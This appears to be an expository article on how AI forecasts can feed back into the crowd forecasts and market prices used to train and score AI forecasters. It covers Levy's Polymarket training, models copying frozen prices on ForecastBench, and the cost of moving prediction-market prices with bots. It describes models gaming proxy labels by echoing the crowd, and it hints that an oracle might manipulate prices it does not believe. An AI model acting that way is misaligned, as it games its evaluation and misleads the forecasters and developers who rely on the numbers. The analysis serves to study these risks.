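# Feedback loops when AI forecasts influence the human forecasts used as their labels

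## Crowd forecasts as stand-ins for outcomes not yet known

An AI forecaster is a program, now usually a language model, that gives probabilities for future events. Developers normally train and test it by comparing those probabilities with what happened. When an event is years away, they can instead compare them with the current forecast of a crowd of people. But the people in that crowd read AI forecasts, ask chatbots for them, or trade against programs that act on them. The crowd forecast used to train or test the model may then partly reflect the model's own earlier output.

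Metaculus, a website that gathers probabilities from thousands of forecasters, hosts many questions whose outcomes won't be known for years. *Will a nuclear weapon be detonated as an act of war by 2050?* (tetraspace, 2020) opened on 1 August 2020 and is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2050. The combined forecast was 20% in December 2024, from 445 people, and 25% by November 2025, from 501.

Suppose someone wants to train an oracle, an AI system that answers questions rather than acting, on this question, with probabilities as its answers. Training adjusts the system over many questions so that its answers move closer to known answers, called labels. The nuclear question has no label yet. If no weapon goes off, the label will arrive in 2050. If one does, the label will arrive sooner, but this hardly helps, because a question of this form can settle early only as a Yes, so a training set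 of questions that settled early would contain only Yes answers. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes the same asymmetry for a question about a new human landing on the Moon before 2030. Without a correction, a forecaster could game the scoring by predicting close to 100% at the start and something lower later.

Waiting for outcomes is a problem for human forecasters too. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* that forecasters asked whether humanity will have travelled to Mars by 2030 would have to wait until then for their pay and trust that the system would still exist. Sometimes waiting cannot help at all. If humans go extinct, nobody will be left to record a Yes on *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, which jzima (2017) posted on Metaculus. The crowd's forecast on that question stood at 1% in October 2025, with about 1,800 forecasters.

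### Outcomes and crowd forecasts

A forecasting question is resolved when someone settles whether the event happened, and the settled answer is the outcome. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve questions. According to Metaculus, they may also declare a question Ambiguous, when reports conflict or are lacking, or annul it, when one of its assumptions has failed. Neither kind is scored, so some questions never yield an outcome, regardless of their date. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, describe other questions whose terms are too vague to settle, such as whether ChatGPT had a good effect on English education.

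A question whose outcome is not yet known can still have a crowd forecast, which is a single probability that summarises many people's forecasts. One of the two main forms is the prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay, say, one dollar if the event happens. If the contract trades at 25 cents, the market's forecast is 25%. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up.

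Metaculus asks people for their probabilities directly and publishes the median, with more weight on recent forecasts. In an example it gives, Alex says 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the published forecast is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, the published forecast drops to 50%, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

A crowd forecast is a proxy label when a developer uses it in place of the unknown outcome to train or score a forecaster.

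### Scoring against the outcome

Forecasts are usually graded by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes counting as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), who introduced a running test of AI forecasters in *ForecastBench*, note that an uninformed answer of 50% scores 0.25. A forecast of 25% on the nuclear question would score 0.0625 if no weapon goes off and 0.5625 if one does.

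The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If a forecaster believes the chance of a detonation is 25% and reports 25%, her expected score is a quarter of 0.5625 plus three quarters of 0.0625, or 0.1875. If she reports 10% or 40% instead, her expected score worsens to 0.21.

A plausible-looking scoring formula can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Metaculus gives the example of a score equal to the probability the forecaster assigned to whatever happened, with higher scores better. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, someone who reports the correct 17% averages 0.72, while someone who reports 5% averages 0.80.

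Properness also requires that a forecast not influence what it is scored against. This condition seldom comes up because simple examples like dice meet it easily, since forecasting a roll doesn't affect the result.

### Scoring against the crowd

Now put a crowd forecast, q, where the outcome was. The oracle gives its report, f, before q is available, so q is still uncertain, with an expected value E[q] and some variance. The expected score is then

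E[(f − q)²] = f² − 2f·E[q] + E[q²]

= (f − E[q])² + Var(q).

The variance does not depend on f, so the expected score is lowest when f equals E[q], which is a forecast of the crowd's forecast. Suppose the oracle's information supports a 10% probability of a nuclear detonation, but also supports expecting a crowd forecast of 25%. Reporting 10% rather than 25% then adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to the expected score. Training lowers the score, so over thousands of questions it will tend to remove a regular penalty like this, even if nobody intends it to.

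Witkowski and colleagues prove that a forecaster who knows the true probability does best by reporting it if and only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its average, given the true probability, equals the true probability. An unbiased crowd forecast can still be wrong in any single case. The real outcome is also an unbiased label, but a very noisy one. For an event with a 10% probability, it is 1 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.1.

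A single outcome is a noisy label for an event's probability, so a crowd forecast can be attractive even where outcomes exist. If an event has a 10% chance of happening and the crowd says 25%, the crowd's squared distance from the true probability is 0.0225, while a single outcome's averages 0.09. For one isolated question, the crowd is therefore the closer label on average. Over many similar questions, the advantage reverses if the crowd makes the same mistake every time. The average of four independent outcomes does as well as the crowd, and with a hundred outcomes the expected squared distance falls to 0.0009.

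Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a simulated example about a SpaceX flight. They favour market forecasts as labels when the training data contain few comparable events, and outcomes when the data contain many. They also warn that a model trained only on market forecasts will have difficulty surpassing the market.

### Why the substitute is reasonable, and what it assumes

The main argument for crowd forecasts is that they combine different people's information, while individual biases tend to cancel. Metaculus' crowd forecasts also have a good record. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports a Brier score of 0.127 (lower is better) over the whole life of questions up to March 2023, about half the score from always forecasting 50%. Because only resolved questions can be scored, this is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts thirty years ahead.

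Witkowski and colleagues tested whether crowd forecasts could replace real outcomes when scoring forecasters. They used one season of the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, with 426 forecasters and 98 questions from 2013 and 2014. Their proxy for each outcome was the average forecast, pushed towards 0 or 1 by a fixed formula that turns 70% into about 84%. Scores against this proxy predicted each forecaster's accuracy on other questions almost as well as scores against the real outcomes did. The result is encouraging, but these forecasters had no language models to consult.

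The other argument is that crowd forecasts "tend toward ground truth as the resolution date approaches". Karger and colleagues give this reason for scoring forecasts on unresolved market questions against the previous day's crowd forecast. The argument is persuasive for a question that closes next month but offers little support yet for one that closes in 2050. If the crowd moves from 20% to 25% on the 2050 question, it may have learned something, or its mood may have changed.

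Both arguments depend on an assumption about errors. Metaculus says that biases cancel "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way". *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction (2019)* makes a similar point about scores, that a proxy score reflects accuracy as long as the forecasters' reports yield an unbiased proxy. Training a model on crowd forecasts requires a more specific assumption, that the crowd's errors are independent of the model's. If the crowd's errors are independent in this way and average to zero, they add the same expected amount to every forecaster's score, so the better forecaster still has the better expected score.

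Suppose the crowd's forecasts depend on the model's. The true chance of an event is 10%, but the model forecasts 25%, and people who have seen that forecast also settle on 25%. The model's squared error against the crowd is then 0, a perfect score. A model that correctly forecast 10% would get a worse score of 0.0225.

Witkowski and colleagues knew that a proxy made from forecasts would be slightly biased in practice. They did not worry much about strategic forecasters exploiting the bias, because forecasters would need to know what it was, which they thought perhaps unlikely. That judgement is fair for people in a tournament, but it applies poorly to a model whose own forecasts helped to produce the bias and which learns from thousands of labels that share it.

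### The loop

The dependence can arise, and then renew itself, in four steps.

1. A model makes forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* counts 173 bots, programs that post forecasts without a person approving each one, on 297 scored questions between January and April 2026.
2. The forecasts reach the crowd, through bots that trade or post and through people who consult a model before they answer.
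3. A developer records the crowd's number as a label.
4. The label trains the next model, and that model makes forecasts in its turn.

The second step is the least obvious one. Metaculus leaves bots out of its combined forecasts by default, which closes the most direct route on that site. But people can still look at what the bots produce, and they have some reason to, because *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that bots now forecast better than the general public, though worse than the best forecasters, and come near the accuracy of Metaculus' own crowd. Forecasters there also read one another's reasoning. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* encourages them to post it in the comments and approvingly describes the result as "a feedback loop". Arguments that forecasters take from chatbots can spread in the same way. Still, showing that each step can happen does not show that all four steps have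 formed a loop on any particular question, or that the effect is large where they have.

Similar loops occur in other fields. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes AI output that influences human behaviour, which then enters the data for later models. In the paper's example, algorithms that predict house prices influence what people pay for houses, and those prices shape the next predictions. This is a case of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes what it is scored against.

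The house-price algorithm changes the event it forecasts. Early 2020 forecasts did too, by prompting local lockdowns to slow the spread of Covid-19, as Karger and colleagues recall. In cases like these, anyone can still compare the forecast with an outcome, such as the house's sale price or the size of the epidemic.

An AI forecast about nuclear war by 2050 may have no effect on the likelihood of war but still shift what 501 Metaculus forecasters believe. If their belief is the proxy label, the AI's score depends on it, and the outcome may not show whether the label was wrong for another two decades. A forecast can also affect both the label and the event if opinion about a war or a bank run helps to bring it on, but the two effects call for different checks. Waiting for the outcome can eventually show that the crowd followed a mistaken model, but not what would have happened if nobody had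 published the forecast.

How much the loop matters depends on how far the crowd follows the model. The influence weight, w, is the share of a crowd label that comes from the AI forecast. When w is 0, people formed their number without the model, and when w is 1, the label equals the AI forecast. This simplification is good enough to reason with, though a share suits an average better than a median. In Metaculus' example with three forecasters, Alex could go from 80% to 99% without moving the median, whereas Bailey's departure moved it by ten points.

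Suppose people would forecast 20% on their own, the model forecasts 40%, and w, the weight people give the model's forecast, is a quarter. The crowd label is then 25%. The label would also be 25% if people had reached that number without the model, so a developer who sees only the published number cannot tell whether the model influenced it.

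## How crowd forecasts are used to train and score AI forecasters

### Training on market prices alone

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis, Levy (2025) trained small language models on the 512 questions with the highest trading volume on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. The only label for each question was its current market price. Levy assumed that this price was close to the event's true probability, because prediction markets have a better record than individual experts or polls.

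The models were versions of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Qwen 2.5 is a family of freely available language models. For each question, a separate AI system searched the web and briefly summarized the news. The Qwen model read the question, its rules and the summary, then produced 16 different answers, each ending in a probability. A program scored the answers against the market price. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, then made the better-than-average answers more likely and the others less likely.

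Apart from a reward for using the required format, the score was the negative cross-entropy between the price, q, and the model's forecast, f:

reward = q·ln f + (1 − q)·ln(1 − f)

The reward is highest when the forecast f equals the market price q. If the market price is 25%, a forecast of 25% receives −0.562 and a forecast of 10% receives −0.655, even if the event's true probability is 10%. A forecast that matches the price still receives a negative reward unless the price is 0% or 100%. Levy limited the loss on any question to 5, because a forecast of exactly 0% or 100% could otherwise produce an infinite loss.

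The average rewards, with sample standard deviations, were as follows.

| Model | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | −1.661 ± 0.023 | −0.415 ± 0.120 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | −0.975 ± 0.035 | −0.305 ± 0.007 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | −0.995 ± 0.148 | −0.406 ± 0.275 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | −0.62 ± 0.10 | no training |

All three Qwen models finished ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model made by Anthropic. Levy ran each size twice, and the 7-billion-parameter version produced both the best run and the worst. Its lead over Claude is the least secure, because its spread of 0.275 is wider than its lead of 0.21. Size made no clear difference by the end. Levy attributes this to the short summaries, which limited how well any model could do. With longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the trained models did.

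These scores measure agreement with Polymarket, so they do not show that the trained models predict events better than Claude does. A model could earn a higher reward by learning what Polymarket prices usually look like, such as how often a dramatic event trades at a few cents, and Claude had no practice at this. If Polymarket overpriced some kind of event, a model that learned the overpricing would score higher than one that didn't. Scoring the same forecasts against outcomes, once the markets had closed, would test forecasting skill much better.

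The market price was sometimes a much better guide than the AI-written summary. One question asked whether the ceasefire between Israel and Iran would be broken by 11 July 2025. The summary, written that October, misstated events and gave the answer as Yes. The model's forecast was 100%, while the market price was 0.6%.

A model could also have succeeded by finding the price in its summary. In a note added in October 2026, Levy reports that of the 1,024 summaries (a short and a longer one for each question), one contained the exact price, seven contained a figure close to it, and another ten quoted old prices that were well off the current one. Four of the eight summaries with exact or close prices were among the short ones used for the results above. Since the penalty on any question is at most 5, Levy calculates that these four could change the gap between two models by at most 5 × 4/512,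 or about 0.039.

That calculation averages over all 512 questions, but Levy compared the trained models with Claude on only the last 128, the validation set. If all four leaks fell in that set, the limit would be 0.156. This is still smaller than the 0.2 to 0.3 gaps between Claude and the trained models, and Claude received the same summaries, so leakage probably doesn't explain the result.

The training and validation questions also came from the same period, which the note describes as regrettable. The models had not seen the last 128 questions before, but any mood that affected Polymarket prices at the time could have helped them on both sets. In Levy's later experience, separating the questions by date makes little difference. A more basic limitation for the feedback loop is that the training treats every price alike, whether people alone set it or bots contributed.

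### How noisy are outcomes?

Levy preferred prices because a single outcome gives little information about a probability. To test how much this matters in training, Levy used school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. One copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned from the correct answers. For another copy, Levy treated each answer as a percentage and used it to draw a random label of 100 or 0. A problem with the answer 40 had a 40% chance of being labeled 100. A third copy earned rewards only for correct formatting.

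Levy then measured each copy's accuracy. The copy trained on correct answers was right about 75% of the time, and the copy trained only on formatting about 67.5%. Training on random results gave an average accuracy of about 65% over several sets of draws, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. At this scale, then, training on labels that were right on average usually gave slightly lower accuracy than training only on formatting.

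However, the simulation compares outcomes with exact probabilities, and a market price is only an estimate. The simulation gives a good reason to prefer true probabilities as labels, but it doesn't show how wrong a price can be before outcomes become better labels.

Levy also tried real outcomes as labels, using resolved questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a play-money market. The models could look up old versions of Wikipedia articles, which kept later news out. They ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy attributes this to noise in the outcomes, but the trial also used different questions and a different source of information, so comparing it with the Polymarket experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

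The training method may also have been at fault. It divided each answer's advantage over the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec later found that removing this division improves calibration, meaning that events forecast at 70% happen closer to 70% of the time. In a 2026 note, Levy accepts that this finding weakens the thesis's results on outcomes.

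Other researchers have had more success training on outcomes. Lee and colleagues report that Benjamin Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on Polymarket outcomes and improved its Brier score from 0.214 to about 0.197, level with OpenAI's o1. This is a modest gain in predicting events, which Levy's experiment did not measure. After enough passes through the same questions, however, a model trained on outcomes can drift towards forecasts of 0% and 100%, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that it has stopped searching and reasoning properly.

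### Choosing between earlier prices, later prices and outcomes

A developer doesn't have to choose between today's price and the final outcome, because a market produces a new price every day. Lee and colleagues consider a forecast made in December about a SpaceX flight that will be settled in March, with a preliminary test in February. The December probability depends on the chance that the test succeeds (π), the chance of a successful flight after a good test (β), and the chance after a bad one (α):

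P = πβ + (1 − π)α

Suppose π is 60%, β is 80% and α is 30%. The correct December forecast is then 0.48 + 0.12, or 60%. If the crowd thinks the test has only a 40% chance of success, its December price will be 50%. By February the test result is known, and the price moves to 80% if the test succeeded or 30% if it failed. In March the outcome is 1 or 0.

A developer with many flights like this one could average their labels. If the crowd makes the same mistake about the test each time, the average December price stays at 50%, with a squared error of 0.01 however many flights there are. The average February price has an expected squared error of 0.06 divided by the number of flights, and the average outcome has 0.24 divided by that number. For a single flight, the December price has the smallest expected squared error. The average February price has a smaller error than the average December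 price once there are at least seven flights, and the average outcome does once there are at least 25.

The February price does well here because the crowd no longer has to guess the test result. The example also favors this price by assuming that the crowd judges the flight correctly once the test is over. If the crowd were too optimistic after every good test, the February price would repeat that error, and with enough flights the outcome would be the best label. In their own simulation, Lee and colleagues also found cases where the intermediate price did better than both alternatives.

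A later price can also serve as a label when no outcome exists yet. Lee and colleagues give two justifications. First, a later price close to 0 or 1 can stand in for the outcome if such prices have usually been right in the past. This would not help with the question about nuclear detonation by 2050, where the crowd is at 25%. Second, a later price reflects news that the earlier forecast lacked, so it may be a better estimate of the probability even when it is nowhere near 0 or 1. This would apply to the nuclear question, provided that the crowd moved because of news.

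The analysis treats prices as noisy estimates of the event's real probabilities. It ignores the possibility that the model's December forecast influenced the February price. A later price reflects more news, but traders have also had more time to read the model's forecast, so the price is not necessarily more independent of that forecast.

Where no market exists, Lee and colleagues suggest using the model's own later forecast as the label. A forecast made at the same time would teach the model nothing, but by February the model can search for the test result and revise its answer. The influence weight w is 1 from the start because the label is itself the AI forecast, so all the useful information comes from news that arrives between the two forecasts. If the model overestimates SpaceX's chances by 15 points in both December and February, the label contains the same error, and repeated rounds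 of training could preserve it. Lee and colleagues warn that later forecasts are poor labels if the model is inaccurate. They are mainly concerned with noise, though, and a stable bias would be harder to notice.

### Combining the price with the outcome

Lee and colleagues recommend using prices and outcomes together to give a model a better chance of surpassing the market. One option is to reward the model for matching the outcome but penalize it for moving far from the market price. The penalty could be smaller for markets with few participants, whose prices are less reliable. Another is to give the model the price as an input and let it learn when to depart from that price.

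*Approaching human-level forecasting with language models* (2024), by Danny Halawi and colleagues, introduced an earlier method. As Lee and colleagues describe it, a forecast counted as correct if it was within 15 percentage points of the market price, in the direction of the outcome. If the market price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast between 60% and 75% counted as correct. If the event didn't happen, the same rule would give a range of 45% to 60%.

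The outcome adds a direction that the price alone lacks, and the 15-point limit keeps a single surprising result from pulling the model to an extreme. But the limit also keeps the model close to the crowd. If the crowd says 25% and the true probability is 5%, a forecast of 5% never counts as correct, even when the event doesn't happen. A forecast of 25% is always on the edge of the interval, so if the edges count, a model that copied the crowd would always be scored as correct.

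This method needs an outcome for every question. While a question is still open, a mixed label has only its price part, so it lacks the protection that an outcome gives.

### Provisional scores on ForecastBench

Developers also use crowd forecasts to score models they trained in other ways. For open market questions on ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues originally used the previous day's crowd forecast as a provisional label and later replaced it with the outcome. With nightly updates, new models could get scores on all their market questions without waiting years for the outcomes.

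ForecastBench also showed some of the models a crowd forecast before they answered. This forecast, called the frozen price, is the market's value on the day the organisers build the question set, usually ten days before forecasts are due. If the frozen price is 25% and the crowd later moves to 27%, a model that copied the frozen price gets a provisional score of 0.0004, which is almost perfect. A model that independently forecast 10% scores 0.0289, even if 10% was the correct probability. On open questions, models shown the frozen price therefore had a large advantage that didn't require any skill at forecasting events.

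The provisional scores no longer seem to count on the main leaderboard. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum analysis with published code, reconstructs the superforecasters' leaderboard score from resolved questions alone. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments, and their median forecast is ForecastBench's main human reference. On the 57 resolved market questions that they answered, their Brier score was 0.0830, against 0.1003 for the market. Dominus added the difference, −0.0173, to the market's average score across the whole benchmark, 0.0769, and converted the result to the leaderboard's scale. This gave 75.58, and the leaderboard showed 75.6. The close match suggests that open questions don't affect the figure.

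The scale is the Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. They first called the index strictly proper but later corrected this. On a single question, a forecaster can expect a better score by exaggerating to 0% or 100%, but this incentive nearly disappears over hundreds of questions.

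ForecastBench still uses the market price to score resolved questions. It subtracts the market's Brier score, based on the price on the day forecasts were due, from the forecaster's, so that forecasters who answered harder questions aren't at a disadvantage. The label is the real outcome, and the price only measures difficulty. This is much safer than using the price as the label, because a model can't improve its score by agreeing with a mistaken crowd. However, scores still depend on how accurate the market is. If AI traders made prices more accurate, a forecaster with the same Brier score as before would get a worse adjusted score.

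### How much do AI forecasters rely on the price?

In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that several models were copying the frozen market price. The clearest case was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within about 0.5 percentage points of the price. Copying put GPT-4.5 ahead of several newer models on market questions.

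Dominus examined the question on a larger scale, using 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions from 33 rounds of the benchmark. Of 531 sets of forecasts with at least 50 resolved questions each, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, including 9 above 0.99. Among the top 30 entries on the leaderboard, an anonymous entry had the highest share of forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price, at 67%.

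The best evidence about what the price contributes comes from ForecastBench's own test models, which the organisers run twice on identical questions, with and without the frozen price in the prompt. Dominus compared 30 such pairs of runs. Adding the price improved the score in 29 of them, with a median gain of 15.7 points on the Brier Index. Only the price differed between the two runs in each pair, so it must have caused the improvement. The models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged, so on average their changes made it worse.

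Resemblance to market prices is weaker evidence that outside teams used those prices in their entries. About half of the market questions have a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%. If an event is nearly certain not to happen, two competent forecasters may both say 1% without consulting each other or the market. Those questions also raise the correlation, because any sensible forecaster will give high probabilities to the near-certain events and low probabilities to the near-impossible ones.

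Outside teams do not publish their prompts, so when an entry is close to the market price, the system may have used the frozen price, looked up the live price, or reached a similar number from the same news. Bastani and colleagues expect it to become harder to tell these cases apart, because models with web access could find the relevant market without being told to. An earlier Cassi AI system was named *ensemble_2_crowdadj*, which suggests an adjustment using the crowd forecast, but the name alone is weak evidence.

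The superforecasters who provided the human reference also had the frozen market price on their market questions, so their forecasts weren't independent of the market. One of them wrote that the "current market price of 36% is about right".

Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after correction for multiple tests. Cassi's current system and the superforecasters came closest. The Forecasting Research Institute had reported in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, but it cautioned that the results fit parity better than a lead.

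The calculation compares the 442 entries with the price on the due date, although Dominus describes them as losing to the price they were shown. The due-date price is ten days newer and its Brier score is about 0.0076 better, so a program that copied the price it was shown would also count as losing. The count therefore overstates how many entries did worse than the price they were shown, though the general finding that few systems improve much on that price seems sound.

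These results are about how crowd forecasts influence AI forecasts. Once a question resolves, the outcome can show whether relying on the crowd was a good idea. If a developer uses the crowd forecast as both an input and the label, the input already contains most of the answer, and a high score may only mean that the crowd forecast has not changed much since the model saw it.

### Training without crowd labels

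Developers can avoid crowd labels by using only questions that have resolved. FutureSearch (2026), a company whose bot ranked first of 163 in a Metaculus tournament that summer, says it did most of the work behind its rankings on a benchmark of such questions. Developers can test changes to a bot on these questions immediately, instead of waiting for new ones to resolve.

Training on outcomes leaves out every question without an outcome, including nearly all those about 2050. The developer must hope that skill learned on events a few weeks or months away carries over to events decades away. This may be reasonable for general habits, such as checking how often similar events have happened, but short-term outcomes can't confirm that the skill carries over.

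Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, tried a method that trains a forecaster on a second language model's grades and needs no outcomes or prices as labels. The second model graded each stage of the work, for instance on whether the forecaster had searched for relevant facts, checked its sources and given a sound basis for its probability. Invented facts and other serious errors incurred a fixed penalty. The resulting model, with 35 billion parameters, had a Brier score of 0.151 on 229 resolved ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.184 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On 126 recent Polymarket questions it scored 0.147, worse than the human reference score of 0.134.

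Such grades are available immediately, so in principle this method could train a model on the 2050 question. But the grader is another AI system, and it may give high grades to reasoning that contains mistakes the grader would also make. The tests also covered only questions that had already resolved, so they provide no evidence about accuracy over decades.

Chai and colleagues describe most recent training as based on realized events, market outcomes or delayed labels. They name no developer that trains on crowd forecasts at large scale, and neither do Levy or Lee and colleagues. This is weak evidence that nobody does, because large AI companies keep the details of their reinforcement learning private, as Levy points out. Levy's experiment shows that computing power is not an obstacle, since training a model with up to 7 billion parameters took two to three hours on a single high-end chip.

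## How trading bots change a market price

Levy's models learned from Polymarket prices without any record of who had set them. A bot with enough money can change a price by itself. People who disagree with the new price affect it only if they trade too.

### From a trade to a price

Polymarket and Kalshi, a US exchange for similar contracts, match buyers with sellers through an order book, which is a list of waiting offers. Suppose the highest offer to buy a Yes contract is 39 cents, while sellers offer 100 contracts at 41 cents, 150 at 44 cents and 300 at 51 cents. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) measures price as the midpoint between the highest buying offer and the lowest selling offer, which is 40 cents here.

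A bot now buys 250 contracts. It takes everything on offer at 41 and 44 cents and pays $107. The cheapest remaining offer is 51 cents, so the midpoint rises to 45 cents. If the event's true probability is 40%, the contracts are worth $100 on average, so the bot's expected loss is $7. The bot can then raise the midpoint to 50 cents by posting its own offer to buy at 49 cents, and it pays nothing more unless somebody sells to it.

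How far a purchase moves the price depends on how many offers are waiting. Polymarket's market on the 2024 US presidential election had few offers at first. A given amount of money moved the price more than ten times as far then as it did near the election, according to transaction data cited in *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026).

Some markets have too few traders to keep an order book full. For these, the economist Robin Hanson designed the logarithmic market scoring rule, a formula that lets a program quote a price at all times and accept every trade. If traders have bought y Yes contracts and n No contracts, the program calculates

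C = b·ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

and charges each trader the amount by which the trade raises C. The price of Yes is e^(y/b) divided by the sum in the brackets. The liquidity parameter, b, determines how much money it takes to move the price. Buying Yes contracts leaves n unchanged, so the cost of raising the price from p to r simplifies to

cost = b·ln[(1 − p)/(1 − r)].

With b = 100, a bot that moves the price from 0.40 to 0.50 pays 100·ln(0.60/0.50), or about 18.2 units, for about 40.5 contracts. Each contract pays one unit if the event happens. If the true probability is 0.40, the contracts are worth 16.2 units on average, so the bot's expected loss is only about 2.0 units.

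Smaller moves cost even less, because the expected loss grows roughly with the square of the price change. Raising the price from 0.40 to 0.45 loses about 0.5 units on average, and raising it to 0.41 loses about 0.02. A higher b makes every move cost more, but it also raises the most the market's operator can lose. With a starting price of 0.50, that maximum is b·ln 2, or about 69 units when b is 100.

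The bot need not intend to mislead anyone. If its language model forecasts 50%, the same purchase has an expected profit of 2.0 units by the model's own estimate, and the price ends up in the same place. (A later section considers why an oracle might gain from moving a price that it doesn't believe.)

The example assumes that no other trader corrects the price. If the price stays at 0.50 until a developer records it as a label, the label is 10 points too high. If other traders notice the error and sell before then, the label may be correct.

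### Do other traders push the price back?

Economists long thought that prices would recover quickly from manipulation. In a 2004 review, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz concluded that attempts to manipulate prices had little visible effect beyond a short transition. In the 1990s, Colin Camerer had placed random bets on racehorses and cancelled them after about 12 minutes, and their effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. But a horse race settles the same day, and racetrack bettors may largely agree on what the odds should be.

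Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran a much larger test on Manifold, reported in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly divided 817 markets into three groups. They bought enough Yes shares to raise the price by 5 percentage points in one group, bought enough No shares to lower it by 5 points in another, and left the third alone. Because the assignment was random, later differences between the groups can be attributed to the trades.

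The trades opened a 10-point gap between the average prices of the two groups of markets traded. The gap was 7.5 points after a week and 6.9 after 30 days. After 60 days it was 5.6 points, or 5.9 among the 771 markets still open. The 60-day estimate has a 95% margin of error of more than 2 points either way, but it is clearly above zero.

Rasooly and Rozzi had expected prices to return only part of the way. In their mathematical model, traders have limited money and dislike risk, so each limits how much they bet against a price that looks wrong. They simulated a market with 11 traders, whose beliefs ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, and pushed the price from 50% to 55%. On average, the price reversed about 40% of the push and settled near 53%.

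Some traders may also take the new price as information. Rasooly and Rozzi represent this with a learning rate, the weight a trader gives to the market price when revising a belief. A trader who thought 30% and has a learning rate of 0.2 moves to 35% when the price is 55%. At a learning rate of 1, traders adopt the market price as their belief, and the simulated price never moved back toward its earlier level. At lower rates, it moved back further when there were more traders or when they agreed more beforehand.

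The real markets followed a similar pattern. The table gives the share of the shift that had disappeared after one week.

| Type of market | Shift reversed | Comparison group | Shift reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | No trading | 19% |
| Same question also on Metaculus | 47% | Not on Metaculus | 23% |
| More traders than the median | 33% | Fewer | 17% |
| More total trading than the median | 31% | Less | 19% |

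Only the difference in the first row is significant at the usual 5% level. Busy markets also differ from quiet ones in other ways, so these comparisons don't establish what made prices recover. The Metaculus result still makes sense, because traders who can see an outside estimate have less reason to learn from Manifold's price. An outside estimate would help less if the same AI forecasts had moved it too.

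The markets in the experiment were small, with 27 traders on average. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would cost more than 200 units of Manifold's play money to move. Those 200 units were worth $2, which users could give to charity but not withdraw. Traders may not have bothered to correct prices because so little was at stake.

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a second experiment with real money, in markets Manifold opened in late 2024 using a currency users could redeem for roughly one US dollar per unit. They moved prices up or down by 4 points in 110 of these markets, spending an average of $15.72 on each. The initial 8-point gap between the two groups shrank, perhaps faster than in the first experiment, but prices in the group they had pushed up stayed higher on all six days with complete data. Manifold then closed these markets, so nobody knows how long the effect would have lasted.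 Among markets with recent trading, the reversal was about as large as in the first experiment (43% compared with 51%), so real money made no obvious difference.

Both experiments used a single trade per market. A bot that runs a language model every morning can trade again whenever the price drifts away from its forecast, and Rasooly and Rozzi expect repeated bets to work better than one. To affect a crowd label, a price change only has to last until the developer records the price, which can be less than 60 days after the trade.

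### Can a manipulator improve the price?

Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (2009) that manipulation can make prices more accurate. A manipulator loses money to other traders on average. This chance to profit leads more people to study the question, and their trades add information that the market would otherwise have lacked.

The first part of the argument can be checked with Hanson's scoring rule. After the bot moves the price from 0.40 to 0.50, a trader who knows that the true probability is 0.40 can buy No contracts until the price returns to 0.40. She pays about 22.3 units for contracts worth 24.3 on average, so her expected profit is 2.0, which equals the bot's expected loss.

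In Hanson and Oprea's model, traders know which way manipulators lean on average and allow for it, so the expected lean doesn't affect the price. They can't predict how far a particular manipulator will push, and this uncertainty makes good information more valuable. Poorly informed traders seem to play a similar role on Kalshi. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) used 41.6 million trades and found that people bet too heavily on Yes in markets that mostly settle as No. These bettors' losses help market makers, who offer to trade at quoted prices, cover their own losses to better-informed traders.

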